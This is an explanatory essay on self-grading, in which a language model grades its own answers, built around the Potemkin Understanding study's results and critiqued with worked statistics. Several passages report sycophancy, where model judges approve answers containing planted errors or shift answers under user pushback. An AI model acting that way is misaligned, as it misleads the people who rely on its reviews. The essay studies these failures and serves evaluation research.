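# Self-grading as an automated detector of model failures

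## What does it mean for a model to grade its own answers, and why do it?

Self-grading tests a language model without an answer key. A script asks the model a question. Then, in a new query, it gives the same model the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is correct. If the model marks the answer incorrect, the script counts a failure. The model can also write the questions, in which case the whole test runs without a human.

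*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with an example from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that Anthropic has since replaced. The first question asked how two people are related if they share great-grandparents but not grandparents, and Claude correctly picked "second cousins". Claude then had to write and answer a related question. In its question, someone at a family reunion tells you that his father's grandfather and your mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude answered that the two of you are third cousins, but in a separate query it rejected that answer.

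The answer was correct, so the grade was wrong. The children of two brothers are first cousins, the grandchildren are second cousins and the great-grandchildren are third cousins. The father in the story is a grandson of one brother and the mother is a granddaughter of the other, so you and the person at the reunion are third cousins.

### Keys, judges and fresh queries

Most tests of language models use an answer key. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a known right answer to each, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A standard example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. Its questions are multiple-choice and cover academic and professional subjects, so a script can grade an answer by comparing letters. But somebody has to write the key, and it can't be used to grade answers to new questions, even on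 the same concepts. Benchmarks also become less useful once they are saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) lists MMLU among the saturated benchmarks.

A language model can grade answers in place of an answer key. The model that produces an answer is the answerer, and the model that grades it is the judge (some papers say evaluator or validator). In self-grading, one model fills both roles. Mancoridis and colleagues prompt the judge to act as an expert tutor and mark an answer correct only if all of it, including the reasoning, is correct. The judge may reason at any length but must finish with the single word "correct" or "incorrect", which a script reads. The process starts from a benchmark question, called the seed question, and the model then writes related questions about the same concept.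 A disagreement is a grade that differs from the expected one. Mancoridis and colleagues also give the judge altered answers, in which the model has been told to insert a subtle error. The expected grade is "correct" for an ordinary answer and "incorrect" for an altered one.

The model grades its answer in a separate query because a language model's output depends on all the text it is given. If the request for a grade came at the end of the same conversation, the model would be continuing a text in which it had just argued for the answer. A fresh query contains only the question, the answer and the grading instructions, so the model has to assess the answer anew. However, the same model is doing the grading, so it still has the same gaps in what it learned.

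A language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. At temperature zero the software should always take the most likely piece, but Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, note that OpenAI's models of that time varied somewhat even at that setting. They had found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often gave different forecasts when the wording of a question changed. To see how much of this was chance, they put the identical question to a model four times, and concluded that randomness explained less than 20% of the large discrepancies. Randomness presumably causes some self-grading disagreements too.

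A judge can go wrong in two ways. It can mark a right answer as incorrect, which is a false alarm, or mark a wrong answer as correct, which is a missed error. Take 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a hypothetical judge that produces these grades:

| | Judge marks it correct | Judge marks it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | 72 (accepted properly) | 8 (false alarm) |
| **Answer is wrong** | 8 (missed error) | 12 (caught error) |

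Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks incorrect, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of right answers that it marks correct, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Filling in the rows requires an answer key; without one, the script has only the column totals, 80 accepted and 20 rejected. In this example the rejection rate happens to equal the true error rate of 20%, but 8 of the 20 rejected answers are right and 8 of the 80 accepted answers are wrong.

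### The oracle problem

Software engineers ran into the lack of an answer key decades ago. A test oracle is a procedure that tells a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and they call the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues write in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that researchers have made large advances in generating test inputs automatically, but much smaller ones in automating the check on outputs. The hardest cases are programs that people write to find an answer they don't know, which the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called non-testable programs. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, a post for teachers of the subject, treats oracles as heuristics that are useful but sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

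One early remedy was the pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program written by a different team, perhaps in another programming language. Testers compare the outputs of the two versions. Self-grading is similar, except that the same model both produces the answer and checks it. Two teams may well make different mistakes, but a model that has learned something false can give a wrong answer and then approve it, and the script will record an agreement.

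Metamorphic testing is the closer precursor to self-grading. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking relations between several outputs of one program, since a tester can know how outputs should relate without knowing what any single output should be. Their clearest example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. If the network is large, nobody can easily confirm that a path of length 34 is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The tester therefore runs the program in both directions, and if the lengths differ, the program has a bug. Equal lengths don't prove that the program is correct, since it may be wrong by the same amount in both directions.

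In general form, a metamorphic relation is an implication. If the inputs stand in some relation to each other, then the outputs must stand in some other relation:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

Here $f$ is the program, the $x$'s are the inputs, $\mathcal{R}_i$ is the relation between inputs ("same two points, swapped"), and $\mathcal{R}_o$ is the relation between outputs ("same distance").

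This notation comes from Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), who applied the idea to language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. One of their relations is that a paraphrase should not change the answer. They asked GPT-4 (a version from November 2023) whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" for the original wording and "entailment" for a paraphrase, so at least one answer had to be wrong, and no answer key was needed to see it. Over 561,267 tests of such relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Hermes 2, all models from 2023 and 2024, the outputs broke the expected relation 18% of the time on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%.

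Cho and colleagues checked 937 of those violations by hand and found many false positives, most of which they attributed to the method's limits in dealing with natural language. Swapping the ends of a path is exact, but a "paraphrase" may change the meaning slightly, and then two different answers can both be right. For the more complex rewrites they used a language model (Hermes 2 again), whose output they spot-checked but did not formally validate. Letting a model write part of the test makes the test less reliable, and self-grading depends on a model for much more of it.

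The word "sound" has different meanings in these sources. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, so it misses no errors. Fluri and colleagues call a check sound if every violation it reports is a real bug, so it raises no false alarms. The terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" avoid this ambiguity.

### Consistency tests before self-grading

*Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) applied this kind of reasoning to systems that answer questions about photographs and paragraphs. One system correctly answered "1" when asked how many birds were in a photograph, but then answered "no" when asked whether there was 1 bird and "yes" when asked whether there were 2. Hand-written grammatical rules produced the follow-up questions by turning a question and its answer into a new question whose answer logically follows. For example, "How many birds?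 1" implies "Are there 2 birds? No".

The test is valid only if the implications hold, so Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers check a sample. The workers saw the original question and answer but not the photograph, and had to answer the implied question or abstain. They answered 99% of the implied questions about photographs, and 97% of those answers matched the implied one. They answered unrelated control questions about the same photographs only 13% of the time. None of the seven systems tested reached an average consistency above 75%. On "are there n+1?" questions like the one about the birds, the three photograph systems were consistent only 22% to 35% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. These were small specialised systems from 2017 and 2018, and the percentages don't apply to current models.

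Their second experiment has held up better. They added implied questions to the training data and retrained the systems. For one system that answers questions about photographs, consistency rose from 72.7% to 94.4% on implied questions generated by rules, but only from 73.0% to 75.6% on those that crowd workers had written freely. So a system can become very good at one form of consistency check while hardly improving on the questions people would ask.

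In the work of Ribeiro and colleagues, the benchmark supplied the right answers. Fluri and colleagues studied questions for which no one can supply them: positions in chess, which programs play better than any human, forecasts of future events, and legal decisions on which experts differ. They describe their approach as a form of metamorphic testing. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since a team cannot win without doing so. If it gives less, one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

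The researchers found many violations of their rules. The probability of an event and the probability of its opposite should sum to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases for GPT-4's forecasts in 2023, and in 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo's. In a bail experiment with records of 1,560 real suspects, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail in 78 cases but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Most of the rules come from logic, probability or the rules of chess, so a violation means there is a real error somewhere. The researchers checked model-written paraphrases by hand but acknowledged that some unsound ones might remain. They also warned that a model that passes every check may still be wrong.

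### What changes when the model holds the marking pen

Self-grading follows the same basic logic as these tests. A model whose answers and grades were always right would never reject its own answer, so a rejection means that something went wrong, at least if the question has a definite answer. But self-grading lacks the outside support that the earlier tests had. Ribeiro and colleagues used rules that people had vetted, and Fluri and colleagues used arithmetic. In self-grading, the model writes the question, the answer and the verdict, and any of the three may be flawed.

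Self-grading takes much less human work than conventional testing. Alongside their self-graded test, Mancoridis and colleagues built a conventional one covering 32 concepts in literature, game theory and psychology. To produce its 3,159 labelled data points, they recruited economics PhD students to write examples, hired psychologists to annotate Reddit posts and model outputs, and graded poems themselves. The self-graded test needs a handful of prompts and a budget for queries. Researchers can rerun it on each new model and use it in any subject in which the model can write questions, including those where experts are scarce. Mancoridis and Hitzig used related tests to cover 491 concepts and ten models without an outside label for any generated output.

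Self-grading is also of practical interest because companies increasingly build software in which a model checks its own work. For example, a coding agent writes a change to a program and then reviews it, or a medical assistant gives advice and then checks that it has included the safety warnings. If the model applies a different standard when checking its work than when producing it, it may flag sound work or approve bad work.

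Whether a disagreement counts as a failure depends on what one wants to measure. Mancoridis and colleagues count every rejected answer, whether the answer or the grade was wrong, because a model that understood the concept would have got both right. By that standard, the cousin question counts as a failure. Someone measuring how often Claude misinforms people about their relatives should leave it out, since the answer was correct, but someone deciding whether to let Claude review its own answers should include it.

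## How does the procedure work, and what did it find?

Counting every rejected answer as a failure depends on a theory of what exams measure. Mancoridis and colleagues note that many benchmarks for language models began as exams for people. A student who does well on a good game theory exam almost certainly understands the material, because people who misunderstand it get some of the questions wrong. The researchers built two tests of whether the same inference holds for a model. One uses human labels, and in the other the model grades itself.

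### Interpretations, keystones and potemkins

In the paper's framework, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules separate haikus from other poems. "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is only a fact, since no general rule follows from it. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of text strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is $f^*$. The set of interpretations that people can hold, including mistaken ones, is $\mathcal{F}_h$.

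The framework assumes that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of strings that exposes every human misunderstanding:

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

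A person who gets everything in the keystone set right must have the correct interpretation of the concept. For many concepts, the researchers accept a single correct definition as the keystone.

The set of possible interpretations for models, $\mathcal{F}_l$, may contain misunderstandings that no person has. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches $f^*$ on the whole keystone set but differs from $f^*$ on at least one other string. Each such string is a potemkin, named after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. If $\mathcal{F}_l$ and $\mathcal{F}_h$ are the same, an exam for people is also valid for models. A single potemkin shows that the keystone set is not a valid test of that concept for models.

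Even then, a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam. But we can't infer from that score that the model can do everything else a person with the same score could do.

In the researchers' opening example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". The researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", and its reply suggested that it could tell they don't. It's hard to think of a misunderstanding of rhyme that would lead a person to give all three responses.

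Other cases are less clear. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic objects that people also fail to apply concepts they can define, though perhaps less often than models do. If that's right, a definition is not strictly a keystone, because some people would define a concept correctly without interpreting it correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on their tasks for comparison. They address this concern with selected model errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make.

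### Showing a model its own examples

A model that can define a concept but not apply it might have a wrong but stable idea of the concept, like a person who consistently writes haikus with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables. Or it might have conflicting ideas, and use one to write examples and another to judge them. Mancoridis and colleagues devised a preliminary test to distinguish these cases. They asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each of 32 concepts (12 literary techniques, 9 game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases). This produced 2,880 items. They then asked each model, in a separate query for each item it had written, whether the item was an example of the concept.

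A slant rhyme pairs words with similar but not identical sounds. If a model offers "time" and "mine" as an example but later grades the pair as not a slant rhyme, the test records a mismatch. A model with a stable misconception passes, since it would accept its own 5-8-5 poem as a haiku. The test therefore detects inconsistencies within the model but misses errors that appear in both its answer and its grading.

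The incoherence score is twice the share of mismatches. Half of the items are non-examples, so a model that answers "yes" to everything gets half of the items wrong and scores 1. A model that answers at random also scores 1, and a model that always recognises its own examples and non-examples scores 0.

The average score was 0.22, so models misclassified 11% of their own items. Most of the mismatches came from GPT-4o, which scored 0.64, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.61. Each misclassified nearly a third of its items. The other seven models averaged 0.11, misclassifying between 5% and 6% of theirs.

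Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored worst on game theory. Claude's score was 1.04, which is no better than tossing a coin, and GPT-4o's was 0.88. An example in game theory is often a table of payoffs, and one wrong number can turn it into a non-example. If a model makes that mistake when writing an example but correctly rejects the example when judging it, the two answers will mismatch even if the model has only one idea of the concept. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which are about the same age, scored only 0.16 and 0.18 on the same concepts.

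### From one benchmark question to ten grades

The warm-up test is limited to a prepared list of concepts and to judging whether something is an example of one. The main procedure can start from any benchmark question with a known answer. The paper's appendix gives the prompts, which work as follows.

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, and a script checks the answer against the benchmark's key. If the answer is wrong, the question drops out. If it is right, the question becomes a seed question.
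2. The model receives the seed question and the name of its concept. It must write five other questions that test whether someone who understands the concept "truly" understands it.
3. The model answers each related question in the role of an expert tutor. It may reason step by step, but must finish with its single best answer, and with an explanation if the question asks for one.
4. The model gets each of its answers back and must introduce "a subtle error", one that a person who knows the concept would recognise. If the answer is already wrong, it may leave it as it is.
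5. The model grades the ordinary answer and the altered answer, and should pass only what is completely correct. The grading prompt does not reveal where the answer came from or whether it contains a planted error.

One seed question leads to five related questions, ten answers and ten grades. This takes 22 queries, with one for the seed question, one to write the related questions, five for answers, five for alterations and ten for grades. People supply the seed question and its key, but the script uses the key only in the first step. The model produces the related questions, the answers and the grades.

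The seed question serves as the keystone set, but is much weaker than the one the theory describes. A keystone set should rule out every human misunderstanding. A single four-option multiple-choice question can't do that, since a person who guesses has a one in four chance of answering correctly.

In the example of the cousins at the family reunion, the model's rejection of its own answer counts as one disagreement among the ten grades. (The illustration in the paper carries the label "Claude Sonnet 4", a later model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the results.)

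### Why the altered answers are there

Mancoridis and colleagues added the altered answers because language models tend towards sycophancy, which here means approving whatever they are shown. If a judge marked every answer correct and saw only ordinary answers, there would be no disagreements, and the model would look flawless. With the altered answers included, the same judge would get half of its grades wrong, because half of the answers are altered and it would approve them all.

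The potemkin rate is twice the share of disagreements. Let $A$ be the share of ordinary answers that the judge marks incorrect, and $B$ the share of altered answers that it marks correct. If there is one altered answer for each ordinary one, the share of disagreements is the average of $A$ and $B$, and doubling it gives their sum:

$$\text{potemkin rate} = 2\times\frac{A+B}{2} = A+B$$

The rate is 1 for a judge that approves everything ($A=0$, $B=1$), rejects everything ($A=1$, $B=0$), or decides by coin toss ($A=B=1/2$). It is 0 only for a judge that accepts every ordinary answer and rejects every altered one.

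Under this formula, different kinds of failure can produce the same score. A model that rejects 10% of its ordinary answers and accepts 52% of the altered ones gets a rate of 0.62 because it is too lenient with planted errors. If those percentages were swapped, the rate would be the same, but the main problem would be that the model often contradicts itself. Mancoridis and colleagues publish only the combined figure for each model.

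The model is allowed to leave wrong answers unchanged. If it does, the judge sees the same text twice, and the script counts "correct" as the right grade for the first copy and "incorrect" as the right grade for the second. A judge that gives both copies the same grade will therefore produce exactly one disagreement, whichever grade it gives.

The researchers present the resulting rate as a lower bound on the true one because a judge may also approve an ordinary answer that is wrong, which the script doesn't count. The procedure didn't measure whether the rate is still a lower bound after accounting for the false alarms and the doubling.

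### Nine models, two scores

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The table lists them from lowest to highest potemkin rate. Its last column gives the share of disagreements before doubling.

| Model | Incoherence score | Potemkin rate | Grades that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 19% |
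| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 25% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 | 33% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.19 | 0.82 | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 0.13 | 0.82 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 | 43% |
| **Overall** | **0.22** | **0.62** | **31%** |

The headline figure of 0.62 means that 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. For Llama, Qwen and Gemini the share was above 40%, not far from the 50% that random grading would produce. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had no clear advantage. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model from the same company.

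The potemkin rates are the same in the preprint and the conference proceedings. Six of the incoherence scores differ by 0.01, which does not affect the substantive conclusions. For example, Mancoridis and colleagues give 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.02 for o3-mini in the proceedings.

The standard errors, which indicate how much a rate would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the test with new questions, are more puzzling. GPT-4o's is 0.06, about what one would expect from 200 independent grades. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is 0.02, which suggests about 1,500 grades, and Qwen2-VL's rounds to 0.00, which would take more than 38,000. The paper doesn't say how many seed questions each model received. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, but the order of models with similar rates, such as GPT-4o (0.46) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.50), could easily be due to chance.

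### The models that contradict themselves most have low potemkin rates

A model that does badly on one score does not necessarily do badly on the other, even though both come from asking a model to judge its own work. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have by far the highest incoherence scores but two of the three lowest potemkin rates. In contrast, o3-mini hardly ever misclassified its own examples (0.03) but has a potemkin rate of 0.66, and Gemini has the highest potemkin rate but one of the lowest incoherence scores.

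Across the nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5, but it is about +0.3 without GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few models, neither correlation is reliable, but there is no sign that the two tests measure the same thing.

Strictness may be part of the reason. A strict judge will reject many of its own examples, which raises its incoherence score, but it will also catch most of the planted errors, which lowers its potemkin rate. A lenient judge accepts its own examples but lets subtle errors through. It can still do well on the non-examples in the warm-up test, because those didn't have to be subtle. For instance, two words that sound nothing alike are a valid non-example of a slant rhyme and are easy to recognise as one.

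This would be consistent with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet being strict judges and o3-mini and Gemini being lenient ones, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm it. That would require separate counts of mismatches for examples and non-examples, and of disagreements for ordinary and altered answers.

The difficulty of the material is another possible explanation. Each of the nine models in the table wrote its own examples, related questions and altered answers, so their scores come from different tests. A model can make the warm-up test easier by sticking to textbook examples, or the main test harder by writing demanding questions.

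### How the scores compare with human labels

The test with human labels offers a way to see which of the two scores is more informative. It used the same 32 concepts as the warm-up test and seven of the nine models, leaving out o1-mini and o3-mini. Each model first had to define each concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. They found 94.2% of them correct. For every concept that a model had defined correctly, they then gave it three kinds of task:

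- **Classifying:** deciding whether something is an example of the concept.
- **Generating:** writing an example that meets extra conditions, such as a given theme or a required word.
- **Editing:** changing something so that it becomes an example or stops being one.

The potemkin rate on classifying was 0.55. Like the self-graded rate, this figure is doubled, so models got 27% or 28% of the items wrong. (The main results table in the proceedings has 0.44, but its rows average 0.55, as does the breakdown in the appendix.) The rates on generating and editing were both 0.40, which means models failed 40% of those tasks. These rates are not doubled, because a model can't get such tasks right half the time by guessing.

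In one failure, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. Given sides of 7 and 2, it then proposed 4 for the missing side, although 2 and 4 add up to only 6. In another, it correctly defined a haiku, then completed the first line, "___ man", with "Old", which made two syllables instead of five.

Other tasks are hard enough that failing them is weaker evidence of a missing concept. One game theory prompt requires a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes that cannot be improved for one player without harming the other. It may also require every number to be different. A person who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong on the first attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, and some of those failures may reflect trouble keeping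 track of the numbers more than a missing concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether one definition is too little to count as a keystone. In a simulation, they required a correct definition plus some correct classifications, then checked whether the model got ten further classifications right. The share of concepts that passed rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four extra classifications, a gain the researchers call modest. But ten out of ten is a strict standard. If errors were independent, a model that gets 85% of items right would meet it only about 20% of the time, and one that gets 91% right would meet it about 39% of the time.

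Mancoridis and colleagues regard the self-graded rate of 0.62 as corroborating these results. The sizes of the rates are hard to compare because the tasks differ and only some of the rates are doubled, so the order of the models is a better guide. Ranking the seven models by the average of their three human-labelled rates gives an order similar to the one from the self-graded potemkin rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes first in both, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 take the next two places. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is about 0.8. Seven models is a small sample, but this is evidence that the self-graded rate carries some information about how well a model applies concepts.

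The incoherence score, by contrast, has a rank correlation of about −0.7 with the human-labelled failure rates, so the models that contradicted themselves most tended to do best by human standards. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that failures to apply concepts reflect a deeper incoherence within the models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, misjudged almost a quarter of the examples that people had labelled but only 2% of its own, so if it misunderstands those concepts, it does so consistently.

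Some of DeepSeek-R1's classification errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous posts rather than misunderstandings of the concept. It made most of its errors on psychological biases, where its doubled rate was 0.82, against 0.18 in game theory. For the biases, the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists on whether the writer of a Reddit post showed, say, naive cynicism. Most of the other models also had a higher rate on biases than in game theory.

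Self-contradiction is therefore a poor guide to which of these models apply concepts badly. Mancoridis and Hitzig later reported a related pattern, in which more self-consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to known mistakes.

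## Does a disagreement prove that the model failed?

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that their self-graded potemkin rate is a lower bound on the true one. Suppose the judge rejects an ordinary answer. Either the answer was wrong and the model failed as answerer, or it was right and the model failed as judge, because a judge that understood the concept would have accepted it. There must therefore be at least as many failures as rejections, and there may be more, since the judge may also accept wrong answers. They add that a model would also show misunderstanding if it wrote questions unrelated to the concept, although they did not find models doing this.

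A model that rejects its own answer has contradicted itself, but it takes three further premises to get from the contradiction to a misunderstood concept:

- The question has one determinate answer. Otherwise the answer and the grade may both be defensible.
- The verdict reflects the concept, and not the wording of the answer, the strictness of the judge or chance.
- A slip in either role counts as misunderstanding, even if the model would get the same thing right on another attempt.

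### The third cousins

In the family reunion example, the answer "third cousins" was right, and the judge was wrong to reject it. The paper's figure labels the result "Incoherent", and its caption describes a model that fails to agree with its own answer, without mentioning that the answer was right.

The question has one correct answer, at least if the brothers were full brothers. The figure doesn't show any reasoning, so we can only guess why the judge rejected that answer. It may have skipped a generation. The story mentions two grandfathers who were brothers, and people whose own grandfathers were brothers are second cousins. A judge that overlooked whose grandfathers they were would get "second cousins" and reject the correct answer.

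A person who knows exactly what a second cousin is could make that mistake too. The third premise determines whether it counts as a misunderstanding of the concept. It does in the paper's framework, because the judge mislabeled a valid string, but in everyday terms it looks more like a counting error.

### What else can change a verdict

Even exam questions written by people don't always have one right answer. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the benchmark that supplied the seed questions, contain errors, based on 14 experts' review of 5,700 of them. If the error is in the answer key, a model passes the seed question by giving a wrong answer. The related questions are even more likely to lack a single right answer, because the prompt asks for questions that test whether someone "truly" understands, which encourages open-ended ones. A model asked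 for the main cause of the First World War might write about alliances and later, as judge, reject that answer for neglecting militarism, even though a historian could defend both positions.

The prompts also set different standards for the two roles. The answerer has to give its "single best answer", while the judge should accept only an answer that is completely correct, including the reasoning. If the best available answer is incomplete, both outputs can follow their instructions and the script will still record a disagreement.

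Studies from 2026 show roughly how much a judge's strictness, an answer's wording and chance can matter. The same effects can arise when a model grades itself, although the studies weren't designed to test self-grading.

*Agent Seer* (2026), a paper on generating test scenarios for AI agents, compared two judges' scores on the same records. The scores for tool calls did not differ systematically, but Qwen 3.5 scored coherence 0.16 lower on average than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did, on a scale where 1 is full marks. According to the paper, neither judge can be called correct without a third judge or human scores. Judging whether an explanation is "completely correct" is probably more like judging coherence than judging tool calls. Each of the nine potemkin rates comes from a different judge, so differences in the judges' strictness directly affect the comparison between models.

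A judge can also grade two answers differently when only their wording differs. *FIGS* (2026) repeated an older sycophancy test in which a judge separately grades a model's answers from before and after a user pushes back, and the test flags changes in correctness. The answers came from GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model. At the fourth level of pushback, the test flagged 93 of 400 exchanges with GPT-4o as the judge and 40 with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, using the same answers and grading prompt. A manual audit of 20 of Gemini's flags found 11 grading errors in cases where only the wording of the answer had changed.

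Chance can change a verdict even when the temperature is set to zero. A company that serves a model processes each request in a batch with others. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of models against professional codes of ethics, explains that a different batch can change the rounding in the computation, which can change the verdict. It cites a 2026 study by Weng, Feng and Xie, in which three identical runs of one judge differed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdict pairs.

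These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much chance adds to a potemkin rate. If a verdict is wrong with probability $p$, two runs differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which lies between $p$ and $2p$ when $p$ is at most one half. So if 6.8% of pairs differ, an otherwise perfect judge gets 3.4% to 6.8% of its grades wrong. Doubling this gives a potemkin rate of 0.07 to 0.14. That is too small to explain the overall rate of 0.62, but it is several times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.36) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.38).

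The noise may be larger at other settings. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, four judges scored the same responses more than once. Differences between the responses accounted for 67.2% of the variance in the scores, and noise accounted for the rest. About 46% of the noise, or 15% of all the variance, came from asking the same judge again, and roughly half of the noise came from differences between judges. Having a judge grade each answer several times and taking the majority verdict would therefore reduce the effect of chance but not change how strict the judge is.

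### What the potemkin rate is made of

The lower-bound argument is easier to check with symbols. Let $e$ be the share of ordinary answers that are wrong, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. The judge rejects a share $s$ of the wrong answers and a share $1-c$ of the right ones, so its disagreements on ordinary answers are

$$d_A = e\,s + (1-e)(1-c)$$

If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, with $s=0.6$ and $c=0.95$, then in every 100 answers it rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones and 4.5 of the 90 right ones, so $d_A = 0.105$.

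Now let $F$ be the share of questions on which the model either answered wrongly or rejected its own right answer:

$$F = e + (1-e)(1-c) = d_A + e(1-s)$$

The last term is the share of missed errors, which can't be negative. So $d_A$ never exceeds $F$, and for ordinary answers the argument is valid if its premises hold. In the example, $F$ is 0.145 and the script finds 0.105.

However, $d_A$ is not a lower bound on $e$, the share of wrong answers. In the example it is slightly higher than $e$, because there are more false alarms (4.5 in a hundred) than missed errors (4 in a hundred). Mancoridis and colleagues define the potemkin rate as the proportion of questions that a model solves incorrectly after passing the keystone, so a right answer that the judge rejects should not count towards it.

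The gap grows as models improve. With $e=0.01$, $s=0.8$ and $c=0.95$, the judge rejects 5.75% of the answers, nearly six times the share that are wrong. Of these rejections, 86% are false alarms.

The reported rate is $d_A + d_B$, where $d_B$ is the share of altered answers that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge in the first example catches planted errors as often as it catches the model's own, so that $d_B = 0.4$ and the reported rate is 0.505. Almost four fifths of that rate comes from planted errors that the judge accepts, and the argument about rejected answers doesn't apply to those.

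The table compares this example with three other hypothetical models.

| Hypothetical model | $e$ | $s$ | $c$ | $d_A$ | $d_B$ | $F$ | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.105 | 0.40 | 0.145 | 0.505 |
| Always answers correctly, approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Often wrong, but a perfect judge | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
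| Wrong half the time, with the same false beliefs in both roles | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

A model that approves everything scores no better than a coin toss, even if it answered every question correctly. It is reasonable to call this a failure, because a judge that accepts planted errors is useless. But the score then counts sycophancy as a misunderstanding of the concept.

The rate can be far too low when a model has consistent false beliefs, because the model grades its own errors as correct. It still grades the planted errors as wrong, because they contradict those beliefs.

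If the judge catches planted and natural errors equally often, and every altered answer is wrong, then $d_B = 1-s$ and the reported rate simplifies to

$$d_A + d_B = 1-(1-e)(s+c-1)$$

The factor $1-e$ is the answerer's accuracy. The factor $s+c-1$ measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A rate of 0.62 could come from a model that is wrong 62% of the time and judges perfectly, or from one that is never wrong but judges badly, with $s+c-1=0.38$. On these assumptions, the reported rate is an upper bound on the share of wrong answers, provided the judge does better than guessing.

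### When the planted error is not an error

Some alterations may not introduce an error. Suppose the model explained that third cousins share great-great-grandparents and, when told to insert a subtle error, wrote that they share a great-great-grandfather. The new version is still true, so a competent judge should accept it, and the script will then count a disagreement.

An alteration can also correct a wrong answer. For example, a model might wrongly answer "no" when asked whether a tomato is botanically a fruit, then change the answer to "yes" when told to introduce an error. A judge that grades both answers correctly rejects the ordinary one and accepts the altered one, so one mistake produces two disagreements. The prompt lets the model leave a wrong answer unchanged, but this doesn't help if the model treats its wrong answer as correct.

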